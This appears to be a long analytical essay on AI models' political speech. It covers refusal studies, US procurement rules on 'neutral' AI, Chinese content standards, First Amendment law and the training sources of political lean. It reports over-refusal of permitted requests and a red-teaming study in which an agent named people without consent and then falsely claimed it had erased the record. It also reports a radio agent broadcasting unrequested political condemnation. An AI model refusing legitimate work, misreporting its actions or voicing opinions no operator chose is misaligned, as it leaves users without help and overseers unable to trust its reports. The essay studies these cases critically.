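The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covers only ten jurisdictions. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal are 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1. The AI models tested are also old by now. By May, newer ones from four of the six developers were running Andon's radio stations.

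### Censorship or caution

Paolo Carozza, the Board's co-chair, told Engadget that the results looked like "censorship by proxy that goes across borders" (*The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). But the Board itself says it can't determine why the models behaved this way. It lists biases in the training data, side effects of later training, deliberate restrictions, or some mixture of these as possible causes. Board member Nicolas Suzor, who helped lead the research, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. Another possible cause is text that governments have shaped, and *Meta Oversight Board study* (Tang, 2026) describes separate research on it.

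The wording of the flyer request suggests a more innocent explanation. It began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction. A model reached through a programming interface normally receives the text of the request but not the sender's location, so these models had no indication that the user was in Australia. They could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Bangkok or Riyadh, where someone can go to prison for a flyer attacking the monarch. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might struggle to get a flyer about Saudi Arabia, but none of its prompts mentioned Brisbane. Repeating the test with the city added to the prompt would be easy and useful.

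Two other results fit this explanation. The models refused to write limericks less often than flyers, and the limerick request didn't mention a protest. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive governments. The Board rightly cautions that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its answers.

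Caution wouldn't excuse the refusals, though. A user in Bangkok probably knows more about the danger than the model does, and a warning would help them much more than a refusal. If the model cites a rule against criticising any world leader, the user learns nothing about the danger and is left with a false belief about the model.

The Board also sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK to find out whether governments had been pressuring AI companies. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that none of them supplied the information. Most said they had no such records or no policy, and London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any records. Of the five countries, only the UK was also in the test of ten models, so even full answers would have revealed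 little about the refusals concerning China or Thailand.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that Meta doesn't control. The Board says the company had no role in the research, and Meta's own Llama model did badly in it. The Board's ambitions are a more plausible source of bias. Engadget reports that the Board wants to work with other AI companies and that none has publicly shown interest, so a finding that these companies need advice on human rights would help the Board. That is a reason to be wary of the word "censorship", but less of a reason to doubt the refusal counts, since human reviewers checked a separate sample of 390 responses and agreed with the automatic labels 97% of the time.

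### A reply about Hong Kong that broke off

In the Board's tests, the user at least saw a refusal. An agent's reply can also stop because the company hosting its model cuts off the text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how, over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail in a private laboratory set-up. One agent, Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot trained and hosted.

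In February 2026, a researcher showed Quinn a headline about a Hong Kong court jailing the media owner Jimmy Lai for 20 years, and asked why this had happened and what it meant. The agent looked up the news. In its logged reasoning, it listed the charges, the closure of Lai's newspaper and the foreign governments that had condemned the sentence. The reasoning stopped after the words "What it means: Escalation of", with the message "An unknown error occurred".

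Quinn's replies about research into censorship by DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, broke off in the same way. One ended with a refusal, in Chinese, to answer for now and a suggestion to change the topic. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to Moonshot's interface. The error message doesn't confirm this, but the Chinese sentence and the topics on which replies broke off make an ordinary fault unlikely.

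The researchers who ran Quinn had not forbidden any subject, and rewriting its persona file wouldn't have helped. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so an operator could avoid a filter in Moonshot's interface by running the model on other computers, but that wouldn't remove any refusals produced by training. To a radio station's listeners, the same fault would seem like a pause or a missing news item.

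This is a much worse restriction than a rule against volunteering opinions, because it cut off a requested summary of public facts and gave the operator a false reason. Under one of the Oversight Board's recommendations, which would apply here, companies should tell users when a law or government pressure has influenced an answer, and name the government.

### Why condemning needs its own argument

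All seven of the Board's prompts and all 512 from The Future of Free Speech were requests. The Board recommends disclosing government demands, publishing policies for handling them, telling users the truth about refusals and checking models for learned restrictions. It doesn't ask any company to build a model that volunteers criticism.

The right to free expression, as the Board uses it, belongs to people. When a model writes a flyer for a protester, the protester decides whether to print it, but an agent that denounces a government unasked isn't helping any user to speak. The argument from truth doesn't support the denunciation either, because listeners can learn everything the video shows without hearing the agent's opinion of the White House.

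Constitutional protection wouldn't fill this gap either, because a right to say something, such as a newspaper's right to print a foolish editorial, isn't a reason to say it. FIRE, a US free-speech group, warns that official pressure on chatbots will become common if courts decide that the Constitution doesn't explicitly protect AI speech, and it may be right.

A better argument starts from Fisher and colleagues' claim that silence favours the stronger side. But an agent that reports the evidence is no longer silent. To justify denouncing the government as well, someone would have to show that the agent's verdicts are reliable and that announcing them does further good.

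Answers to the Board's opinion questions give reason to doubt that models judge governments reliably. Grok 4 Fast gave a favourable answer about China's authorities in 1 of 60 responses, and about Chile's in 1 of 59. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable about China's in all 60. A listener learns little about China from a model that judges Chile just as harshly, or from one that always judges China favourably. These were one-word answers to blunt questions, and a model with time to research might do better, but an agent filling airtime may not take that time.

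Criticism by AI agents would do the most good in countries that imprison critics, since an agent might say what no resident dares to. But under laws like the Turkish ones behind the order against Grok, an agent that starts insulting a president on its own initiative could land its operator in prison, even if the operator never chose to take that risk. An exile who sets up an agent to criticise the government back home is in a different position, because a person made the decision to criticise.

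### When one side's fact is the other side's bias

People sometimes call an AI's statement partisan when it is simply a fact. Grok's original answer about political violence, for example, was correct, and Musk's annoyance didn't make it partisan. Critics of outspoken AI often say that what one person considers a plain fact, another considers partisan. But if a powerful person's objection were enough to turn a fact into an opinion, no AI system could safely state any fact about powerful people.

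In other cases, a judgment really has been presented as a fact. FIRE describes a letter in which an official named Bailey called a chatbot's unflattering ranking of Trump "objectively" wrong, citing the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives. The embassy did move, but Trump's place in a ranking depends on how much weight each action deserves. The chatbot could have avoided the problem by setting out the record and leaving the ranking to the user.

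Letting the government decide which answers count as biased is also a problem. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in reply to factual questions. Calvert notes that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical. A company that fears an FTC complaint has a reason to make its model say less about the administration, even when what the model would have said is true.

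### One day later in Minneapolis

Another objection is that models make mistakes about breaking news. An agent that condemned people on air could have picked up the fake video's claims about James Talarico, as Google's and Microsoft's tools did, and denounced him for something he hadn't done.

The killing of Renee Good is a limited test case. When Claude's station condemned the White House on 8 January, it was clear that an immigration officer had killed her. The Associated Press report a day later named the officer and mentioned that a car had once dragged him.

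An agent that guessed the officer's name on 8 January could have accused an innocent man, while a day later it could have stated the name as a fact. The dragging incident is also relevant to any judgment of the officer, but the station had already broadcast its verdict. Its few listeners would have lost almost nothing if it had waited a day.

An agent has less need to wait before making the other kinds of criticism. On 8 January, it could truthfully report that an officer had killed Good and that the circumstances were in dispute. It could also have helped a protester make a flyer that afternoon, as long as it left out the name and any claim it couldn't support.

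### Who answers for the opinion

Anyone can watch a video to check whether it contradicts a statement, so it doesn't matter who points out the contradiction. The speaker's identity matters much more when someone condemns a government. A columnist who does so has a record that readers can look up, an editor who can demand a correction and a reputation to lose. An agent whose operator can swap its model has no comparable record or reputation.

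Agents are also bad at making amends. Ash, another agent in *Agents of Chaos*, published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised, removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in its context window. Shapira and colleagues conclude that accountability for what such agents do is still unresolved, and they use "responsibility" to mean the responsibility of people and institutions.

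Someone who builds an agent to campaign, and puts their name to it, can answer for what it says. Nobody at Andon Labs had decided to campaign against immigration enforcement, so when Claude's station did, it was not expressing any person's opinion.

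## The case for leaving the choice to whoever runs the agent

A trade union could run a radio agent that campaigns for strikes, and a church could run one that campaigns against abortion. Some people think both should be free to do so, because an agent's political speech belongs to the person or company that deploys it. On this view, the state should let operators give their agents any politics they like, and operators must answer for the results.

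A newspaper can endorse a candidate, and it would be odd for it to lose that right because software wrote the endorsement. Leaving the choice to operators also means that nobody has to define neutrality. For example, nobody has to decide whether a union's radio station is balanced, as long as listeners know that the union runs it.

Leaving the choice to operators is compatible with much of the case for neutral agents, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's neutrality rules are mostly defaults that operators can change. The two views conflict when a developer won't allow the change. OpenAI bars mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, so a political party can't use its models to post endorsements in bulk, even though the party could legally write and post them all itself. Someone who favours operator choice may dislike that rule without wanting the state to overturn it, since OpenAI is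 also entitled to decide what it sells. The party can still run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

### Who holds this view

Civil-liberties groups mostly defend the claim that the state should not make this choice. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, warns that if the US Constitution didn't protect AI output, the government could make models refuse to discuss immigration enforcement or Gaza. He advises readers to imagine their enemies holding this power. The argument works even for people who think AI companies deserve no rights. Barthold has since joined NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, which want those rights.

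Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, took a similar position at a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September. She said that robots have no free-speech rights but users do, and that the rights of developers and deployers reinforce users' rights. She was less sure whether responsibility for harm should fall on the company that made the chatbot, the one that deployed it, or a third that designed its safety policies. So people who agree that the state should not intervene may still disagree about whether the operator is to blame.

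The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution generally protects what AI programs produce. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that users should be able to customise its models' values within limits set by society, even if the company strongly disagreed with some of the results. Anthropic takes a similar approach with customers who use its programming interface. Both companies also have a commercial reason for this approach, since a business that sells to unions and churches would rather not be held responsible for the politics of either.

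### The US order against "woke AI"

Governments that set conditions on AI politics reject at least part of this view. In the United States, the main example is an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It binds federal agencies and reaches AI companies only through the contracts they sign. Agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

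- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer may not intentionally build ideological judgments into its output unless the user prompts them or can readily find them.

The exception at the end makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule. Under the order, vendors should be able to comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. This resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. In theory, a vendor could sell the government a model with an openly stated ideology.

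The order's examples all come from one side. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as the ideology to keep out, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. One example is an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings, a factual error anyone could object to. But Americans disagree about how far systemic racism explains inequality, so a model that treated the concept as illegitimate would be taking a side. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

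### How a vendor shows that a model is neutral

On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) covers every language model that an executive or military department, independent agency or government-owned corporation buys. It exempts national security systems, models acquired under free open-source licences, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

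For example, an agency that wanted a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits would go through these steps:

1. It asks the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.
2. If it wants more assurance, it also asks about training, system prompts, content filters and bias tests. The guidance says agencies may decide that models facing the public need this.
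3. It makes compliance a condition of the contract and of payment.
4. Its staff report outputs that violate the principles.
5. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

The first step does not require a test of political bias. Results from such tests, including tests with paired political prompts, are part of the optional second step, and the vendor runs the tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

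Agencies may also ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That question could expose a filter like the one that seems to have cut off Quinn's replies about Hong Kong. It wouldn't expose changes made to please the federal government, though American users have at least as much reason to know about those.

### From principles to a contract clause

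The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and omitted the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. A vendor that openly disclosed its model's ideology could therefore have complied with the order and still breached the contract. The draft also barred models from refusing government requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

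The June draft dropped the rule about refusals but was stricter on neutrality. Vendors would have had to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft required only "commercial efforts" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version GSA issued at the end of September is much weaker.

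| Version | What the vendor must do | Rule on ideology | Who pays to remove a system that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Comply | No intentional ideological judgments, unless users prompt them or can readily find them | The vendor |
| Draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" | No intentional ideological judgments, with no exception | The vendor, within reason |
| Draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", whether through training, prompts or other listed methods | The vendor, up to a cap set in advance |
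| Clause, from October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" | Mostly gone; the model should put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first | The vendor, up to 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". She told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

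The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". No other US rule comes as close to a test for unprompted political speech, and an agent that behaved like Claude's radio station would presumably fail it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. The clause also makes such a rejection easier. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance issues, but *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it may now suspend one at any time.

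The clause took effect on 19 October and covers agents as well as chatbots, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main set of standing contracts on 6 November.

None of this applies to Andon Labs' stations, which aren't part of any federal contract. The rules could still affect them indirectly. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer might prefer to change the model that everyone uses. It's hard to tell whether any developer has done this. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, presents the company's test results as a response to political pressure, but according to a correction to the article, Anthropic began training for even-handedness in early 2024, well before the order.

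### When the government is the operator

If the choice belongs to whoever runs the agent, the federal government can choose the politics of its own agents. A federal agency that puts a benefits chatbot online is an operator in the same sense as Andon Labs. It also has a better reason than Andon Labs to insist on neutrality, because people can't take a benefits claim to another government.

Supporters of operator choice should therefore object only to the part of the federal rules that covers how vendors train their models, because it can change the model for every other operator, including the union and the church. An agency that writes a neutral system prompt changes only its own chatbot. Even the weakened clause asks vendors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" their models to be objective. Limiting the clause to configuration would give the agency most of what it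 needs without affecting other operators.

### State attorneys general

The complaint that FIRE criticised came from Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump low among recent presidents for his record on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might have broken consumer protection law by presenting biased answers as objective. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

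Bailey's legal theory could work against a company that advertised a neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to favour one party, since customers would have good reason to feel cheated. But the companies in this case hadn't promised that everyone would agree with their chatbots' rankings of presidents.

Like the threat of an FTC complaint, an investigation can make companies more cautious even if it never reaches court, because they have to pay lawyers and hand over documents. Courts can sometimes block these investigations. In May 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because the investigation was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

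The federal government has also accused states of imposing ideology on AI, and both levels of government now say they are protecting AI from other people's politics. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

### China's content rules

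China goes much further than the United States, because its rules apply even to companies that sell nothing to the state. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or that harms national unity. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

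A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets numerical requirements for this. Providers must have a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of those questions. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those.

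A model that declined every political question would fail this second test, so a provider has to train it to give acceptable answers. In 2017, XiaoBing avoided questions about politics but declared its love for the nation, behaviour that would fit these rules quite well.

The Chinese measures also require providers to make their output more accurate. But when an accurate answer would embarrass the Communist Party, providers know that giving it is more dangerous than breaking the accuracy rule. An operator in China can choose an agent's voice, subject and jokes, but can't legally have it oppose the government.

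The US order also combines truthfulness with a rule about ideology, but the penalty for ignoring it is much smaller. A company that rejects the US terms loses government business but can keep selling to everyone else, while one that rejects China's can't legally offer its service to the Chinese public. Turkey's order against Grok fell between the two, since it blocked particular posts after publication.

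### Whether an agent's output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts almost never uphold a law that punishes a political viewpoint. A US government's power over AI agents therefore depends on whether their output counts as speech and on who can claim the right, for which there are three main candidates.

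One argument rests on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign political propaganda unless the recipient asked for it. The decision rested on the recipients' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any. At the September panel, Barthold made the same point by saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. This argument suits AI agents well because it doesn't require a human speaker.

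An operator can use an agent as a tool to express its own views, as a union does when it instructs an agent to campaign for strikes. Barthold compares restrictions on such tools to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which would restrict the newspaper without referring to its content.

Developers have a claim too, because they choose the training data and decide how readily a model jokes or disagrees. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel that some of these choices are expressive but many are not, and that the hard part will be telling them apart.

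Others deny that the output is speech at all. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on a 2021 paper that describes language models as stitching words together by probability, without any intent to communicate. That poorly describes what models can do in 2026, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it, because a very capable model could still produce a statement that no person meant to make. Peter Salib argues similarly in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that because developers build models that can say almost anything, it's hard to treat a particular output as the developer's message.

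### What courts have said so far

The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's private conversations with a boy who later killed himself. His mother sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

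The ruling was narrower than this line suggests. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage of the case, so the company could make a better argument later. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Rulings from 2026 haven't settled the question either. Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, and xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objects that losing First Amendment rights is itself irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

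OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, is contesting that defence.

These cases involve alleged suicide encouragement, nude images and help with a murder. A judge who rules against an AI company in one of them may still not want to let the government control political opinions, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. A case about an agent's political broadcast would be a much better test of the operator's rights.

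A ruling about social media may be more relevant to radio agents. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises a court in San Jose for protecting a platform's decisions to block content but not its decisions to recommend it. Choosing the next song or news story is more like recommending than blocking. If other courts applied this distinction to agents, an operator would have a stronger right to stop its agent from speaking than to let it speak.

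### Buying neutral software and requiring it

A law requiring every AI agent to be politically neutral would face a serious obstacle in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws to stop large social media platforms from moderating political content as they chose. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but its majority wrote that a state can't interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. If AI output is speech, the same reasoning should protect a partisan radio agent.

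Winning on this principle can still take years, and a small operator could run out of money long before it won. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that the Florida case is going to trial despite the principle, because of the standard the Supreme Court set for such challenges.

Buying a model is different from regulating one because the government is spending its own money on something it will use. The executive order relies on this distinction when it says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

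The Supreme Court has put limits on this power too. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) it let the government decide what speech a programme it funds will include. But in a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, it ruled that the government couldn't make the groups it funded adopt its opposition to prostitution as their own policy. It also ruled in 1996 that officials generally can't drop a contractor for criticising them.

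Under these precedents, an agency could probably reject a benefits chatbot that lectures the public about race. Rejecting a chatbot that doesn't do this because the vendor's consumer product had criticised the president would be much harder to defend in court. A rule about how vendors train the model they sell to everyone falls between these two cases, and its legality may depend on how easily a vendor can supply the agency with a separate version.

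### A station with no political instructions

Leaving the choice to the operator works best when the operator has made one. The published part of Andon Labs' prompt doesn't mention politics, so it's unclear whose opinion Claude's agent was broadcasting when it condemned the White House in January.

Andon is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it put the agent on air and could have switched it off. A station that tells a human host to "be yourself" is responsible for the show, but the opinions are the host's. With an AI host, the station is just as responsible, but there may be no person who holds the opinions.

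Anthropic is a worse candidate for the speaker. Its training shaped the agent, but it would be strange to treat the broadcast as Anthropic's message when it broke Anthropic's published guidance that Claude should not volunteer political opinions.

US law gives Andon some support. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court held that organisers don't lose their rights by including many different voices or by failing to edit them into one clear message. By analogy, Andon could say that its message was the experiment of running four unedited AI hosts. But the voices in a parade belong to people, and in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform that lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice at all. That doubt is stronger for Claude's station, because its agent chose both the subject and the side.

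I think this test weakens the operator's claim to be the speaker more than it weakens the operator's duty to answer for the agent. Someone whose dog bites a visitor has to pay, even if they never wanted it to happen. Andon can likewise be responsible for the January broadcasts without having held the opinions in them. The listeners' right to hear the broadcasts doesn't depend on Andon's opinions either, so finding that nobody meant what was said wouldn't automatically allow the state to ban the broadcasts.

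But it can be hard to hold an operator responsible for statements on which it has no opinion. To win a libel case, a US public official must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An operator that never reads its agent's output can say it knew nothing. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes a suit in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is trying a new way to prove that Google had such knowledge or was reckless.

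An operator could remove most of the doubt about whose opinion an agent was expressing by adding one line to the prompt, such as "Say what you think about the government." Courts might worry that this is too easy, but it would at least mean that a person had decided to broadcast political opinions.

An operator can also make that decision after the agent has spoken. Andon may not have known in January what its agent was saying. By the public launch in May, it had published an account of the activism, so it knew what kind of station it might be running when it chose to keep it on air.

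## Whether the politics comes from the model or from its set-up

An operator who wants to stop an agent from campaigning needs to know whether the politics comes from the model, the prompt, or weeks of the agent's own broadcasts. Changing the prompt or the model may do little if the politics comes from somewhere else.

Political speech by an AI agent has four plausible causes. Two of them, the text the model trains on and its later training on people's preferences, shape the model itself, so they affect every operator who uses it. The other two, the agent's instructions and its own earlier output, belong to the set-up.

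### The text a model trains on

A model learns to continue text, so it tends to pick up the opinions that are common in its training data. The best evidence concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with state media articles. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

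About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mention certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in the collection.

To test whether including the text in training data changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a similar but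 weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state's text, so the evidence for those models is indirect. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. When another AI model did the judging, the gap was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5. The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the local language were more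 favourable to the government.

A difference between languages could also come from sycophancy, if a model infers that someone writing in Chinese would like a friendlier answer about China. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because it compared answers to the same questions in the same language.

DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, seems at first an even clearer case. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues. Only DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, including those on Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Six of the others opposed the government on all five.

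On the remaining 19 questions, DeepSeek differed from the majority only once, over the Kuril Islands, which Japan and Russia both claim. A model that had simply been trained on more Chinese text would probably differ on more subjects. Such a narrow set of differences looks more like deliberate training, and China's technical standard requires developers to test their models' answers about the country's political system. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a model can carry political positions wherever an operator uses it, but weaker evidence that those positions came from web text.

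Neither study is about American politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which covers left and right more generally, reports that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset examined, by about three to one on average. Only around 5% of the documents in the main training sets were political. This imbalance could make a left-leaning continuation more likely, but it can't explain why an agent would talk about one killing for eight weeks.

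### Training on people's preferences

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it on comparisons between answers. People or other models choose the better of two answers, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. If the people choosing tend to prefer one side's politics, the model can learn that preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training amplifies a habit. They study agreement with the user, but the algebra applies equally to a political lean. Suppose a share *p* of the model's answers lean left before the training, and the training gives left-leaning answers an average reward of *R*₁ and all others *R*₀. For a small amount of training, of strength *β*, the share changes by about

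*β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*R*₁ − *R*₀).

If half the answers lean left, *β* is 1 and left-leaning answers earn 0.2 more reward than the others, their share rises by about five percentage points. If they earn less, their share falls. Preference training therefore has no built-in direction, and any lean it adds depends on which answers the raters reward.

Some evidence suggests that preference data leans further left than web text. In the datasets that *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* covers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.5 to one in the text for initial training, but by about 4.5 to one in the preference data. However, preference training works through the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one, which document counts don't measure.

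*The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after preference training. It concludes that the training gives only "shallow alignment" and leaves the model's partisan structure intact. If so, preference training mostly covers up an existing lean. That would be a problem for operators of long-running agents, because a model could give balanced answers in ordinary chats and lose that balance in a situation its training didn't cover, such as its fifth week as a DJ.

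Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and developers don't all train for the same thing. Anthropic trains Claude for even-handedness, so its preference training may well reduce a political lean. Nobody has published a comparison of Haiku 4.5 before and after that training, which would be the most relevant evidence here.

### Instructions and persona files

Dube and colleagues make the strongest case that the set-up determines what agents talk about. Part of their argument is that a post takes up only a small share of the context window. The harness also puts the persona file near the start of the prompt every time the agent runs, and models tend to give text there more weight than text in the middle. Topics in which agents discussed themselves made up 10.4% of the topics on Moltbook but 21.3% of the posts.

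They also describe how a factual premise in these files can produce an emotional theme. The standard file states that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its memory. Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about death and forgetting, so they continue this premise as that writing would, and the agents post about their own impermanence.

Andon's starting prompt gave all four agents a similar premise, "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." That might explain why Claude's agent used the word "eternal" thousands of times a day before it turned to Minneapolis, and why it later complained about its working hours. GPT's agent didn't go on to complain about its hours, though, so the premise would have had this effect only on a model inclined to dwell on it.

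Dube and colleagues inspected the files of only one agent and didn't remove any of them to see what changed. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, came closer to such a test. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and changed the persona file, the model, or the file of operating rules and memory settings.

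| What changed | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file (four agents) | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 |
| Rules and memory (four agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file has the largest effect. The size of the effect partly reflects which personas they wrote, since they instructed one to speak rarely and another to argue. The recurring instruction also differed, requiring agents in the persona test to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" but those in the model test only to engage with the platform. The researchers tested one agent per setting and measured style rather than politics.

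Removing a persona may change much less. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a 30-hour run of five agents in a virtual island world, all built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These had no persona file and a much shorter system prompt, but the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of things the agents did.

Instructions also seem to be a fairly weak way to change a model's political positions. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell models to answer 200 yes-or-no questions as a left-wing or right-wing adviser. Most models' answers hardly changed, even when the prompt listed positions on nine topics, although two small versions of GPT-5 were among the exceptions. Putting four political questions, already answered from one side, in the user's message worked better, especially on larger and newer models.

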